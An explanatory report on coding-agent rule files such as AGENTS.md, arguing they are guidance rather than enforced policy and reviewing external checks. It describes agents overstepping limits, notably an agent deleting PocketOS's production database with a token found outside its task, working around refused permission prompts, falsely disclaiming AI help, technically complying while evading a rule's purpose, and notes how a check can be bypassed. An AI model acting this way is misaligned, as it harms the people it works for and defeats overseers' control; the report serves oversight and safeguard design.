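If a team protects its main branch on GitHub, a developer who tries to push to it directly gets an error, and the push fails. A failing test can also stop a developer from merging if the project requires every test to pass. Some developers expect a rule in a rule file to constrain an agent in the same way once the team has reviewed and committed the rule and the harness has loaded it.

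People who take a rule file for enforced policy may know that agents make mistakes, but they see a broken rule as a malfunction. In *The agent is ignoring the Rules* (2026), a Cursor user, droslean, reported as a bug that the agent kept adding features nobody had asked for, although the team's rules forbade it. The user explained that the team relied on rules to keep the model from "going rogue". A Cursor employee answered that the rules had been in the context, but that rules are "strong guidance" and "not fail-closed runtime guards", meaning that nothing blocks the action if the model ignores them. droslean took this answer as confirmation that the product was broken.

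### What committing a rule secures

A rule works as policy only if five things happen. Committing the file takes care of the first.

| Step | Does committing the rule secure it? | How branch protection does it |
|---|---|---|
| The team shares the rule | Yes, for everyone who has an up-to-date copy of the repository | The setting is on the server, so nobody needs a copy |
| The agent's harness loads it | No, this depends on the harness, its settings and the working folder | The server checks every push |
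| The agent understands it as the team meant it | No | The server only has to compare the name of a branch |
| The agent obeys it | No | The server refuses the push |
| Someone notices a breach | No | The developer gets an error message |

The belief already assumes that the rule has loaded, so its errors are in the last three steps. Codex CLI failed at the third step when it read the rule on repeated requests strictly. The agents that submitted their work despite receiving a ban on AI contributions failed at the fourth.

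People can easily overlook that a rule file doesn't report violations. A developer who runs into branch protection learns about the rule even without having read it. When an agent breaks a rule in AGENTS.md, the session continues as normal, and the team finds out only if somebody checks.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the next day.

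The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an API token, which lets a program act on an account, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

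Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. The backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

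Railway recovered the data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway also keeps backups at another site, and the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

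Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour delay didn't cover API deletions. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but the broadest kind was the easiest to create. On either account, a token meant for web domains could delete a production database, which a token limited to staging could not have done.

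### What the PocketOS rules did and didn't say

Crane wrote that the agent had "explicit safety rules in our project configuration", and described these and Cursor's own instructions as two safeguards that failed at the same time. This comes close to treating a written rule as an enforced control. But Crane had also assumed that the token could only manage domains, so PocketOS wasn't relying on the rules alone.

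Crane concludes in the same post that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in places such as the token system. Crane was writing about vendors' instructions to their agents, but the argument applies just as well to a project's rule file, which is also text in the model's context.

Crane and Railway both published the request that deleted the volume. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the request. Crane's post doesn't reproduce PocketOS's own rules, so a reader can't tell whether those rules mentioned databases or tokens, or whether Cursor had loaded them.

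The only evidence of the agent's reasons is what it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it had been given. It also recited a rule from what it called its "system rules": "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a forced push, unless the user asks for them. Crane says the wording is consistent with both Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules, so the rule may not have come from PocketOS's file.

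The rule also doesn't mention what the agent did. A forced push overwrites shared git history, but the agent sent a web request to Railway, a hosting company. In its explanation, the agent connected the two by saying that deleting a database is far worse than a forced push. A careful person would probably extend the rule in the same way. But if PocketOS had enforced the rule exactly as written, by blocking forced pushes and similar git commands, the web request would still have gone through.

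Even a rule that named the production database might not have helped. If the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, it had no reason to think the rule applied. PocketOS is therefore a poor test of whether agents obey explicit safety rules, but it does show how much can depend on a token that the rule file doesn't mention.

### Why an apology proves little

The agent's answer is weak evidence that it had known the rules and broken them, though Crane treated it as such and called it a confession. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the harness makes a new model call. The input contains the conversation so far, usually the rules, a record of the action and the user's angry question. The model then generates a reply that fits this input, and when the input includes both a list of rules and a disaster, a fitting reply is to go through the rules and admit to breaking them. The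 model can reread the record of what it did, but it cannot reliably inspect the computation that produced the action.

A recited rule therefore shows, at most, that the model had the text when it answered. The text may have entered the context after the action, for example when the user quoted it in a complaint. Even if it was there earlier, it may not have influenced the action. Testing whether a rule constrains an agent requires comparing what the agent does with and without it. Lim and Neo made this comparison with read-only files, and two of their three models stopped getting around the protection once a project rule forbade it. That change in behavior is evidence that the rule constrained them.

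Agents can also state a rule correctly and break it anyway. Even in sessions where McMillan's agents had acknowledged the rule, they left out many of the required comments. Dhuri based every verdict on records the agent couldn't change, such as request logs and hidden tests, and treated an agent's own report only as a claim.

Agents in different sessions give contradictory explanations. In droslean's thread, the agent agreed that its behaviour was a product bug and wrote that the rules were "not hints". In *Agent ignoring rules*, another Cursor user quotes an agent saying that nobody could force it to read the rules, and that being called out was "the only enforcement mechanism". Each reply agreed with the complaint it answered. The second was also wrong about the product, because Cursor's hooks can block some actions.

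An agent's promises to do better are no more reliable. In *Cursor ignores project rules*, a user describes asking the agent whether it had followed a project rule. The agent apologised, promised to read the rules before each prompt, and broke one almost immediately. In droslean's case, the agent admitted adding an error check that nobody had requested and wrote that it wouldn't do so again. It later added support for an extra type of web request and then a check on the format of account numbers, apologising each time.

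Requiring an agent to confirm that it has read the rules can also fail. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes how its author told Claude to begin each reply by rereading a rule file and then print a sentence saying it had done so. In one conversation, Claude technically obeyed the instruction but evaded its purpose, and the author didn't notice at the time.

Complaining to the agent often gets the work fixed, but the user has to notice the breach first. A user in *Why does Cursor ignore rules?* had a rule about where to put test files, and the agent put one in the wrong place. When the user asked why, the agent apologised and moved the file. On a larger scale, RepoComplianceBench found that one message about a skipped check got almost every agent to run it.

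An agent's apology may strengthen the belief that its rule file is enforced. "I violated your rules" is what an employee would say after breaking a binding policy, so a user could easily conclude that the rules normally bind the agent and that this was a lapse. In November 2026, after deleting a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, Claude blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. No study has tested how such replies affect what users expect.

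### What makes the file look like policy

Rule files have several features that could lead people to expect enforcement, though the evidence for them is uneven.

A repository often contains files that machines execute, such as a build script and a file that sets which tests GitHub runs on each pull request. AGENTS.md, which is not executed, may sit beside them. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* advises researchers to commit the rule file "like any other source file". People evidently handle the file like code, and this may lead them to expect it to work like code, though that is only an inference.

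Code review could also make a rule file look enforced, though this too is inference. A reviewer can check that a rule is clear and that the team agrees with it, but can't tell from the proposed change whether an agent will obey it. With ordinary code, the project's tests usually run alongside the review and check that the code works. Many rule files probably never get a separate review, though, because they are often added in one large commit with the rest of a new project.

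There is some direct evidence that the word "rules" contributes, because users appeal to it when they complain. The user with the misplaced test file asks, "What is the point of rules if they are ignored?" *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a 2025 bug report, gives the expected behaviour as "rules are accounted for in all cases". But the word can't be the whole cause, because people make the same complaint about Claude Code, whose main file is called CLAUDE.md. In *Agent not follow hard constraint*, a post on Google's developer forum, a self-described non-programmer complained that agents kept breaking what they had set as a hard constraint. Nobody has tested whether people expect less from a file labelled "guidance".

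Everyday experience can also mislead people. In the projects that Voria and colleagues studied, agents followed just over half of the checkable rules every time, and a developer who mostly sees those rules being followed could reasonably assume that the others are too. A working fix can also mislead, because most agents that Dang and colleagues tested followed only about half to two thirds of the applicable rules even when their fix worked.

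Agents also do many things by default that a rule can appear to have caused. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* reports that GPT-5.5 ran the required checks just as often without the rule in AGENTS.md as with it. A team that added the rule and saw GPT-5.5 run its tests would probably think the rule was working, until the team switched to GPT-5.3-Codex, which rarely ran the checks with or without the rule.

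The best-supported reason is that rule files give no feedback on enforcement. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because developers who write a security rule there can't tell from it whether anything will enforce the rule. Faulty code fails to compile or fails a test, but a rule looks the same whether or not a control enforces it.

Yan shows this with two rules written as plain sentences in the same real file. Claude Code's settings can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" sounds more serious, but no built-in setting can detect a secret in a commit, so the project would need a separate scanner.

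It is hard to tell from a rule's wording whether anything enforces it. Yan had a language model judge 870 security rules, and it found a matching control for 23% of rules whose first rule word was "never", 19% for "do not" and 7% for "must". The model was too generous, so the true shares are probably lower. These figures describe what Claude Code's built-in settings could do, and a team may have protected itself in some other way. Yan's conclusion that a developer "can believe a rule is in force when nothing enforces it" is reasonable, but Yan examined files and didn't ask developers what they believed.

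### Complaints from people who expected more

Cursor's forum has many threads about ignored rules, which show that some users expected the agent to be bound by the rules until it broke them. In the thread *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, one user had a file of only eleven lines, which banned summary documents and most docstrings (descriptions inside the code). The agent kept writing both. Cursor's staff looked at one of the requests, confirmed that the rules were in the system prompt, and called the result "model behavior, not a bug in how the rules are delivered".

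The staff also suggested that one rule was ambiguous. It allowed docstrings only for "tools and agents", and the model might have treated them as allowed because Cursor is itself an agent that uses tools. That explanation is speculative, and it wouldn't account for the summary documents, which the file banned outright.

Users react differently when an agent ignores their rules. In *Cursor Does Not Respect Rules*, one user had eight saved memories that all amounted to "Follow the rules", which suggests they hoped adding more text would help. Another user, in the thread about misplaced test files, simplified the rules and removed some contradictions, after which the agent followed them and the user no longer considered it a bug. Others gave up on rules, and one reply to droslean recommends using automated code checks or skills instead.

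We can't tell from these threads how often agents break rules, because people whose rules work have little reason to post. *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, a newsletter that collects similar complaints, has the same limitation. It repeats one developer's unmeasured estimate that Cursor's rules work 20% to 25% of the time. But the newsletter and its sources do show that many experienced users regard the file as a request.

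Anthropic and most other vendors say much the same in their documentation. That could correct the belief that a committed rule file is enforced, but a developer who copies the file from another project may never read the documentation.

The reaction to PocketOS also suggests that many people already expect controls to come from somewhere else. Many users on X thought that user error could be as much to blame as Cursor or Railway, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. On the French site Numerama, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) went further, saying in its headline that the internet sided against Crane. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume.

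### What surveys of developers show

Researchers in two studies asked developers how they supervise agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Both studies relied on volunteers, so neither sample represents developers in general.

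The respondents sound wary of agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim. Majorities said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). After one interviewee refused several of Codex's permission requests during a bug fix, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. In the other survey, 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% said they restrict what the agent can access.

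In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey relied on self-ratings, which tend to be too high. Several interviewees said they understood what they could see, such as the finished changes, but not how the agent decides what to do.

About half of the respondents (50.5%) said they set limits before the agent starts. This is the closest evidence in either study that people take rule files for enforced policy, but it is ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues give "configuration or skills" as examples of how people set these limits. Configuration can include settings that the harness enforces, but skills are mostly text for the model. One interviewee said, "there are directories you can't touch, or commands you can't play with", which could describe a deny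 list or a paragraph in CLAUDE.md. Developers who don't distinguish between the two would be mistaking a rule file for enforced policy, but the study didn't ask about the distinction.

People who distrust agents don't necessarily watch them closely. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, not significantly lower. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use might still explain part of the gap, since people who delegate a lot both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

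Repeated permission requests seem to wear people down. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about such requests over time, and one interviewee worried at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. They then approved most of the overstepping actions it asked about.

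The fifth step, noticing a breach, is harder without a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do. In SWE-CC, about half of the violations were in the agent's actions rather than in the code it submitted. A developer who reads every line of the code but keeps no log would miss most of the violations in the agent's actions, and could go on thinking that the agent follows the rules.

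Weak supervision can therefore leave a project as exposed as the belief that rule files are enforced. A developer may know that "Never touch the production database" is only a request, and still leave a powerful token on the machine and approve commands without reading them. The written rule is then the database's only protection, and correcting the developer's view of rule files would change little.

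### Has anyone measured the belief?

No study appears to have measured how common this belief is. Salerno and colleagues and Wu and colleagues asked about permissions, trust and review, but didn't ask whether people think a rule file is enforced. Most of the developers Cai and colleagues surveyed change rules to correct the AI's errors, so they had seen agents go wrong. But people might add a rule after an error whether they think it will bind the agent or only hope it will help.

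The forum threads show that some people believe committed rule files are enforced, or believed it until an agent broke their rules. The surveys make it unlikely that most regular users trust agents blindly. Any more precise estimate of how many people hold this belief would be a guess.

Researchers could easily test whether developers believe their rule files are enforced. They could show developers their own files and ask, for each rule, what would happen if the agent tried to break it, then compare the answers with the project's settings, hooks and branch protection. A developer who says the agent would be blocked, when nothing in the project would block it, mistakes that rule for enforced policy, whatever they say about agents in general.

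## Which rules can stay in the file, and which need a check outside the model?

A team can go through its own rule file and ask, for each line, what would happen if the agent tried to break it. Often nothing would stop the agent, and for some rules that is acceptable. Four questions help to decide which:

- What does one breach cost?
- Can the team undo it?
- Can a program detect it?
- Would anyone notice it without looking for it?

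How much damage a breach would do matters because even a high compliance rate leaves some breaches. If a rule applies in 500 sessions a year and the agent follows it in 99% of them, it breaks the rule in five. Five stray print statements take a few minutes to remove, but a single deleted production database could put a company out of business.

If the team can undo a breach of a rule, a check can wait until the agent opens a pull request. Otherwise, something has to stop the action beforehand. A person has to do the check if no program can detect the breach. A breach that nobody notices does damage for longer, and the team goes on thinking the rule works.

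### Sorting the six sample rules

| Rule | Cost of one breach | Can the team undo it? | Can a program detect it? | Would anyone notice? | Best mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before finishing | A bug gets further than it should | Yes | It can run the tests itself | Only if something fails later | Required check before merging |
| Use logging, not print | A minute of review | Yes | Yes | Usually, in review | Linter |
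| Do not edit files under generated/ | A fix that later disappears | Yes | Yes, by regenerating the files | Often not until the fix is gone | Required check before merging |
| Never push to main | Unreviewed code for everyone | Usually | Yes | Soon, if something breaks | Permission setting on the server |
| Never touch the production database | Customers' data | Perhaps not | Not reliably in advance | Possibly too late | A credential the agent never receives |
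| Disclose AI help in the pull request | The reviewers' trust | Mostly | Only whether a statement is there | Rarely | Text, plus a signature from the harness |

**Running the tests.** The team mainly needs to know that the code passes, whoever ran the tests. GitHub can run them on every pull request and block merging until they pass. An instruction to run the tests is still useful in the file if it gives the exact command, because an agent that finds a failure can fix it before anyone else sees it. Reviewers should check any changes to the tests, since an agent could make a failing test pass by weakening it.

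**Logging.** A linter can report the line number of every print call. Some programs, such as command-line tools, print their results on purpose, so their files need an exception in the linter's settings.

The check for generated files regenerates them and compares the results with the submitted versions. If they differ, someone edited the files by hand or forgot to regenerate them. A permission setting that blocks edits in their folder would warn the agent earlier, but a script the agent runs might still write there.

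GitHub's branch protection rules for pushes to main apply to every person and every harness. A list of denied commands in Claude Code's settings covers only Claude Code, and it can miss a push because the same push can be written in several ways.

The safest way to protect the production database is to keep its password and any powerful tokens off the agent's machine, and to give the agent a copy of the database with invented data. The team also has to check what each remaining token can do, as PocketOS shows. If a job needs the live database, a person can run the command.

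**Disclosure.** A script can require a statement about AI help, but it can't check whether the statement is true, and some agents have ticked a box saying that no AI was involved. The harness can disclose AI help more reliably because it doesn't depend on the model remembering to do so. Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default, as Sharma notes, but some other tools don't. When contributors use those tools, the project relies on the rule file and on the honesty of the person who opens the pull request.

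Disclosure is the only one of the six that has to rely mainly on text. Real files contain many lines that work better as text, such as a note that the tests take two seconds, or that new code uses logging even though older modules still print.

### ContextCov: a program that writes the checks

Writing a check for each rule by hand takes time. ContextCov, which comes from the same researcher who counted rule files on GitHub, generates the checks from the file. Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, describes the process:

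1. The program parses the file and keeps track of the headings above each rule. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to the backend's tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a statement that makes sense alone, such as an instruction to use pytest for all backend tests.
3. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, code style, program structure, and design principles that need judgement.
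4. For the first three groups, Claude Code writes a short Python program per rule and tries it out on the repository. Developers can read, edit or switch off each check.
5. When an agent breaks a rule, the matching check returns an error that names the rule and often suggests what to do instead.

For example, VS Code's rule file forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov puts its own small program called npm in the first place the computer looks for commands. If the agent tries to run the forbidden command, this program blocks it and returns a message telling the agent to check the build task's output. It passes permitted npm commands on to the real npm. For design principles, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

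Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The projects had no rule files, so a model wrote one for each from its contributor guides, linter settings and automated checks. In one condition, the agent had only the rule file. In the other two, it also received up to five rounds of feedback, from a second language model in one and from ContextCov in the other.

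| Condition | Patches with no violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules and criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

These compliance rates are per patch, so a patch with even one violation fails. All the remaining violations in the ContextCov group were of code style rules.

However, Sharma graded all three groups with ContextCov's own checks, so the agent in the ContextCov group had several chances to pass the same checks it was later graded on. The result shows that agents fix most violations a program points out, much as they did after one round of feedback in RepoComplianceBench. It doesn't show that 88.3% of the patches followed all of the projects' rules. The second model found no fault in 30.1% of the finished patches from the ContextCov group and 29.2% of those written with the file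 alone. Sharma suggests that this model was flagging other problems, which is possible, but its judgments don't support the main result.

The 50.3% is also doubtful. For that group, the paper reports identical results from ContextCov's checks and from the second model's judgement, with 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 faults per patch in each. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree that exactly, so one pair of numbers may be a copying error.

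ContextCov didn't seem to make the agent worse at fixing bugs. The gain over the file alone has a p-value of 0.031, but Sharma compared three pairs of conditions without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it wouldn't be statistically significant after the usual correction. The median session took 240 seconds with ContextCov and 185 without it.

### What goes wrong when a model writes the checks

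Nearly all of the generated programs were valid Python, but a valid program can still check the wrong thing. Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, and they flagged 5,435 possible violations. People reviewed 384 of these and agreed with 82.81%, so about one in six was a false alarm. The total suggests that existing code often breaks these rules, so a team adopting such checks would benefit from applying them only to changed code at first.

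Sharma didn't measure how many violations the checks missed. These are harder to notice than false alarms, because a check that is too narrow reports nothing when it misses a violation. Voria and colleagues had a model write scripts to check rules, and 29% of the accepted scripts tested their rule incorrectly, which gives some idea of the risk.

Vague rules can also cause false alarms, because ContextCov interprets them strictly. "Use pnpm" blocks npm and two other package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that people can correct a false alarm, while missed violations build up unnoticed. Strictness is a fair trade for an unattended agent if a false alarm takes a minute to resolve, but less so if the agent misunderstands the block and spends an hour rebuilding something that was fine.

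Stale rules could also do more harm as checks than as text. An agent that follows an outdated test command can notice that no tests ran and look for the right folder. But if a generated check allows only that command, the agent can't run the right one. Sharma sees an advantage in the block, because someone has to correct either the action or the rule, and suggests that the agent could propose the correction. A person should review that proposal, since the agent would be loosening the rule that had just stopped it.

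Before relying on a generated check, a developer can read it and run it on one change that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Reading the check also shows how the model understood the rule, which is hard to tell from a line in AGENTS.md.

Sharma designed ContextCov for well-meaning agents that make mistakes, not as a security barrier. An agent that calls npm by its full path avoids the substitute program, because the computer no longer has to search for npm. A rule like "Never touch the production database" therefore shouldn't depend on ContextCov.

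### ZORO: asking the agent for proof

Some rules, such as asking the user before choosing a colour, leave nothing in the code for a program to check. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to cover these in *ZORO* by making the agent account for each rule as it works.

Zoro is an add-on for harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code. After the agent writes a plan, another model attaches the relevant rules to each step and adds steps where a rule requires them. The developer then decides how strictly each rule applies. A non-strict rule is only a reminder. For a strict rule, the agent must submit evidence, such as the code that satisfies it, and if the rule is testable, also a test. The agent marks a step complete with a command, which returns an error if the evidence for any strict rule is missing.

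In the paper's example, an agent adds a field to a database and runs a command to move on. The command blocks it because a strict rule requires such changes to also update existing records. The agent then writes a script that updates them, tests it, and submits the script and the test as evidence. The developer can attach notes to the evidence, and at the end a model uses the notes to propose clearer rules.

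To test the system, Ma and colleagues gave the agent Cline, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine large tasks in two applications they had built. Cline did each task once under each of four conditions, for a total of 36 sessions. Two software engineers graded the results, and a rule counted as failed if Cline broke it even once in the session.

| Condition | All rules followed | Process rules | Coding rules |
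|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 51% | 35% | 59% |
| Agent also marks steps complete | 55% | 49% | 59% |
| Rules attached to the plan | 68% | 72% | 66% |
| Rules attached and proof required | 80% | 87% | 75% |

Process rules cover how the agent works, such as asking for confirmation before it deletes something. Compliance with them improved far more than compliance with coding rules. Attaching rules to the plan and requiring proof each added about 12 or 13 points to the overall compliance rate, so a team might get a good part of the benefit just by having the agent put the rules into its plan. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the agent alone. Agents completed more of the requested features with it (77% against 64%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

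The engineers read the chat history as well as the code, so they could presumably tell which sessions had used Zoro. The study is also small, with nine sessions per condition.

The larger weakness is that the agent writes the evidence of its own compliance. Zoro's instructions have the agent enter each test result itself, as part of the command. Ma and colleagues say that the evidence is not a formal guarantee and could give developers false confidence. Some agents also found loopholes. One rule required the page to show changes without a manual refresh, so the agent wrote code that reloaded the page automatically. This satisfied the rule's wording but lost the user's place on the page.

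Ma and colleagues then watched 12 experienced developers use Zoro with Codex on two tasks each. Nine had doubted beforehand that agents would follow their rules. They became more confident as they saw the evidence. The share of enforced rules that passed rose from 77.9% in the first task to 94.4% in the second. The developers refined 13 rules that agents had misapplied, and 12 of them worked the next time. One developer traced a bug to a wrong file path in a rule, which would have been hard to find otherwise.

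All 12 developers said they would use such a system, but Ma and colleagues had recruited them by word of mouth and were asking about their own tool. The developers enforced 56 of the first task's 77 rules again in the second task, though some said they stopped enforcing a rule once they had seen it pass. Stopping saves effort, but one pass is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule in the next session.

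### What outside checks can't cover

Many rules need judgement. For example, VS Code's file forbids one component from using another's storage keys, and a reviewer must know which code belongs to which component to apply that rule. A second model can do this review. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* tells users to put custom review rules in AGENTS.md. The second model may notice what the first one missed because it hasn't spent the session trying to finish the task. But it is still a model reading text, so its comments are better used to advise a person than to block changes automatically.

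A check for forbidden actions also misses any that nobody thought to list. Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance, but PocketOS's founder didn't know that the token could delete a volume. A team can reduce this problem by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs with network access off by default, and on a developer's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the project's folder. An agent under those limits couldn't have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's data, even without a rule against it. Developers still have to loosen some of these limits for real work, and each time they need to consider what else the change would allow.

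False alarms also add up. Suppose a project has 20 checks and each wrongly fails 2% of pull requests:

```
chance of at least one false alarm:   1 - 0.98^20 = 0.33
```

A third of all pull requests would then fail for no good reason, assuming the errors are independent. People would soon ignore the checks or switch them off. A project is better off with a few accurate checks on the rules that matter, and warnings for the rest.

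### Keep the file, split it or drop it?

Once outside checks cover the serious rules, teams commonly keep the file but shorten it. *The AGENTS.md Maturity Curve* (2026) goes furthest, advising teams to delete every rule that a linter, a type checker or another automated check already catches. This avoids keeping two copies of a rule that can become inconsistent. But an agent that learns of a rule only when a check fails has to redo work, so a ten-token line about a slow or expensive check may still be worth keeping.

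In *Audit your Agent files*, Osmani (2026) recommends reviewing the file every few weeks and keeping only what the agent still needs. Osmani writes that many developers hesitate to do this because they fear the agent will get worse. The risk is small for a committed file, since git can restore any line. Osmani also says that agents follow the rules less as a file grows, but McMillan's experiment didn't find this in files of up to 500 lines. Lower cost and fewer stale rules are better reasons to shorten the file.

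Newer models give teams another reason to enforce limits outside the model. Provencher (2026), in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a post for OpenAI's Codex users, warns that old reminders to run tests now lead to unnecessary testing, and that strongly worded limits can make GPT-6 Astra stop when the developer wanted it to continue. Provencher suggests telling the agent what it may do, for example that the local tests use disposable data and can't reach production, so it can run and fix them without asking. That permission is safe only if the tests really can't reach production. A team that blocks that access outside the model can therefore write less restrictive rules in the file.

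Large projects can also move detail out of the main file. WordPress' *Agents and Skills* describes a short root AGENTS.md that points to the public documentation, with further files for particular folders and tasks. WordPress prefers public documentation because contributors read and correct it, whereas errors in a file that only agents read can go unnoticed. However, agents often don't open linked documents, so a prohibition shouldn't appear only in one.

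Sarajčić would give each agent role its own instructions and leave the rules that apply to every agent to mechanisms that can enforce them. A reviewing agent given the builder's instructions may look at the code the way the builder did and miss the same faults. Sarajčić makes Kogen, a tool that works this way and creates no AGENTS.md. The approach suits a team that runs all its own agents. An open-source project can't choose its contributors' agents or assign them roles, so a shared file may be its only way to reach them. Even there, one file won't suit every agent equally well because, as Provencher points out, guidance that helps a weaker model can hold back a stronger one.

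OpenAI deleted the root AGENTS.md from its Codex repository in September 2026. Sharma, who reports the deletion, gives no reason, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one. The deletion came soon after Provencher's post, so the team might have decided that its agents no longer needed the guidance. The team could also have moved the guidance somewhere private or grown tired of maintaining it.

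Despite the deletion, OpenAI's November documentation still sends users to AGENTS.md for review rules, and its own teams have relied on the file. Sera (2026), in *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance*, credits a combination of AGENTS.md, skills and automated GitHub workflows with speeding up work on two other OpenAI repositories. Across the two, merged pull requests rose from 316 to 457 between the previous three months and the three months to February 2026. There was no comparison group, so the file's share of that increase is unknown.
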